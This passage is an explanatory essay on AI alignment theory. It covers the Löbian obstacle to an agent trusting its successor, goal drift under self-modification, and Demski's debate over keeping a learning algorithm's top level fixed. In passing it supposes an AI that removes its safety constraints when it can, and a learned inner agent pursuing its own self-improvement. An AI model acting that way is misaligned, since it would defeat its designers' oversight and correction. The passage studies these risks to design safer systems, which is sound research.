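Salib's argument doesn't use Löb's theorem. Suppose the reservoir agent is certain that its successor has exactly the same goal, but may approve the successor only after proving that the successor's actions will serve that goal. Salib's worry no longer applies, but the agent still can't complete the proof if the successor acts on proofs in the agent's own theory. Now suppose an engineer gives the agent an axiom stating that everything the successor's theory proves is true. This removes the Löbian obstacle to trusting the successor's proofs, but Salib's worry remains, because a successor whose goal is to flood the valley could use true theorems to do it.

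Evidence also affects the two kinds of doubt differently. Better tools for reading an AI's goals, longer tests and closer supervision can reduce uncertainty about what a successor will do, but none of them lets a consistent theory prove its own soundness schema. This may not matter for an agent that acts on probabilities, since it can learn to trust its later judgments without such a proof.

Fallenstein starts from ordinary uncertainty about whether an AI will keep its goals, then argues that an enormous number of changes would require more confidence than anything but proof can give. Löb's theorem becomes relevant only when proof is needed. If Christiano is right that a few dozen closely watched changes would be enough, an agent may still hold back, but it will be because the particular successor looks risky.

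Christiano's estimate seems closer to how people have improved AI so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, made all its gains in 80 rounds, though none of those rounds changed the language model itself. Fallenstein asked about changes to the whole design of a mind, for which there is hardly any evidence yet.

### Keeping the top level fixed

An AI might avoid many of these doubts if some part of it never changed. Abram Demski, one of the researchers behind *Understanding Trust*, discussed this with a commenter after posting a call for collaborators on tiling. The commenter granted that the Löbian obstacle might matter for an AI that rewrites everything about itself on the way to superintelligence. But the commenter suggested that people could perhaps keep the top level of a learning algorithm fixed instead, and make it general enough for the system that learns under it to become very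 powerful. It might then be easier to show that the resulting system has the properties people want.

Current deep learning already works roughly like this, as the commenter noted. A human-written training procedure adjusts the network, which can acquire abilities its designers never specified. The earlier arrangement with an untrusted proposer and a trusted checker is stricter, because the fixed part, the checker, must also approve everything the system does.

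Demski said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought results about probabilities and expected value could be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious. He also preferred to prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, rather than making the system prove that each of its actions is safe. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents.

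But he questioned whether people could know that the top level would stay fixed. If they don't understand the algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains an agent with its own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the system would become after unlimited training doesn't help much, since an interesting system would take too long to get there. The commenter replied that a good enough argument for the whole system's safety would also show that no such agent could grow out of control. Demski's objection seems to apply to this too, because the argument would have to cover parts of the system that nobody has identified.

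A fixed top level could therefore be enough for very capable AI, but its builders need some reason to expect the level to stay fixed. In the call for collaborators, Demski wrote that if an AI would remove its safety constraints when given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it. So he wanted constraints that an AI would choose to keep, even if nobody planned to let it change itself.
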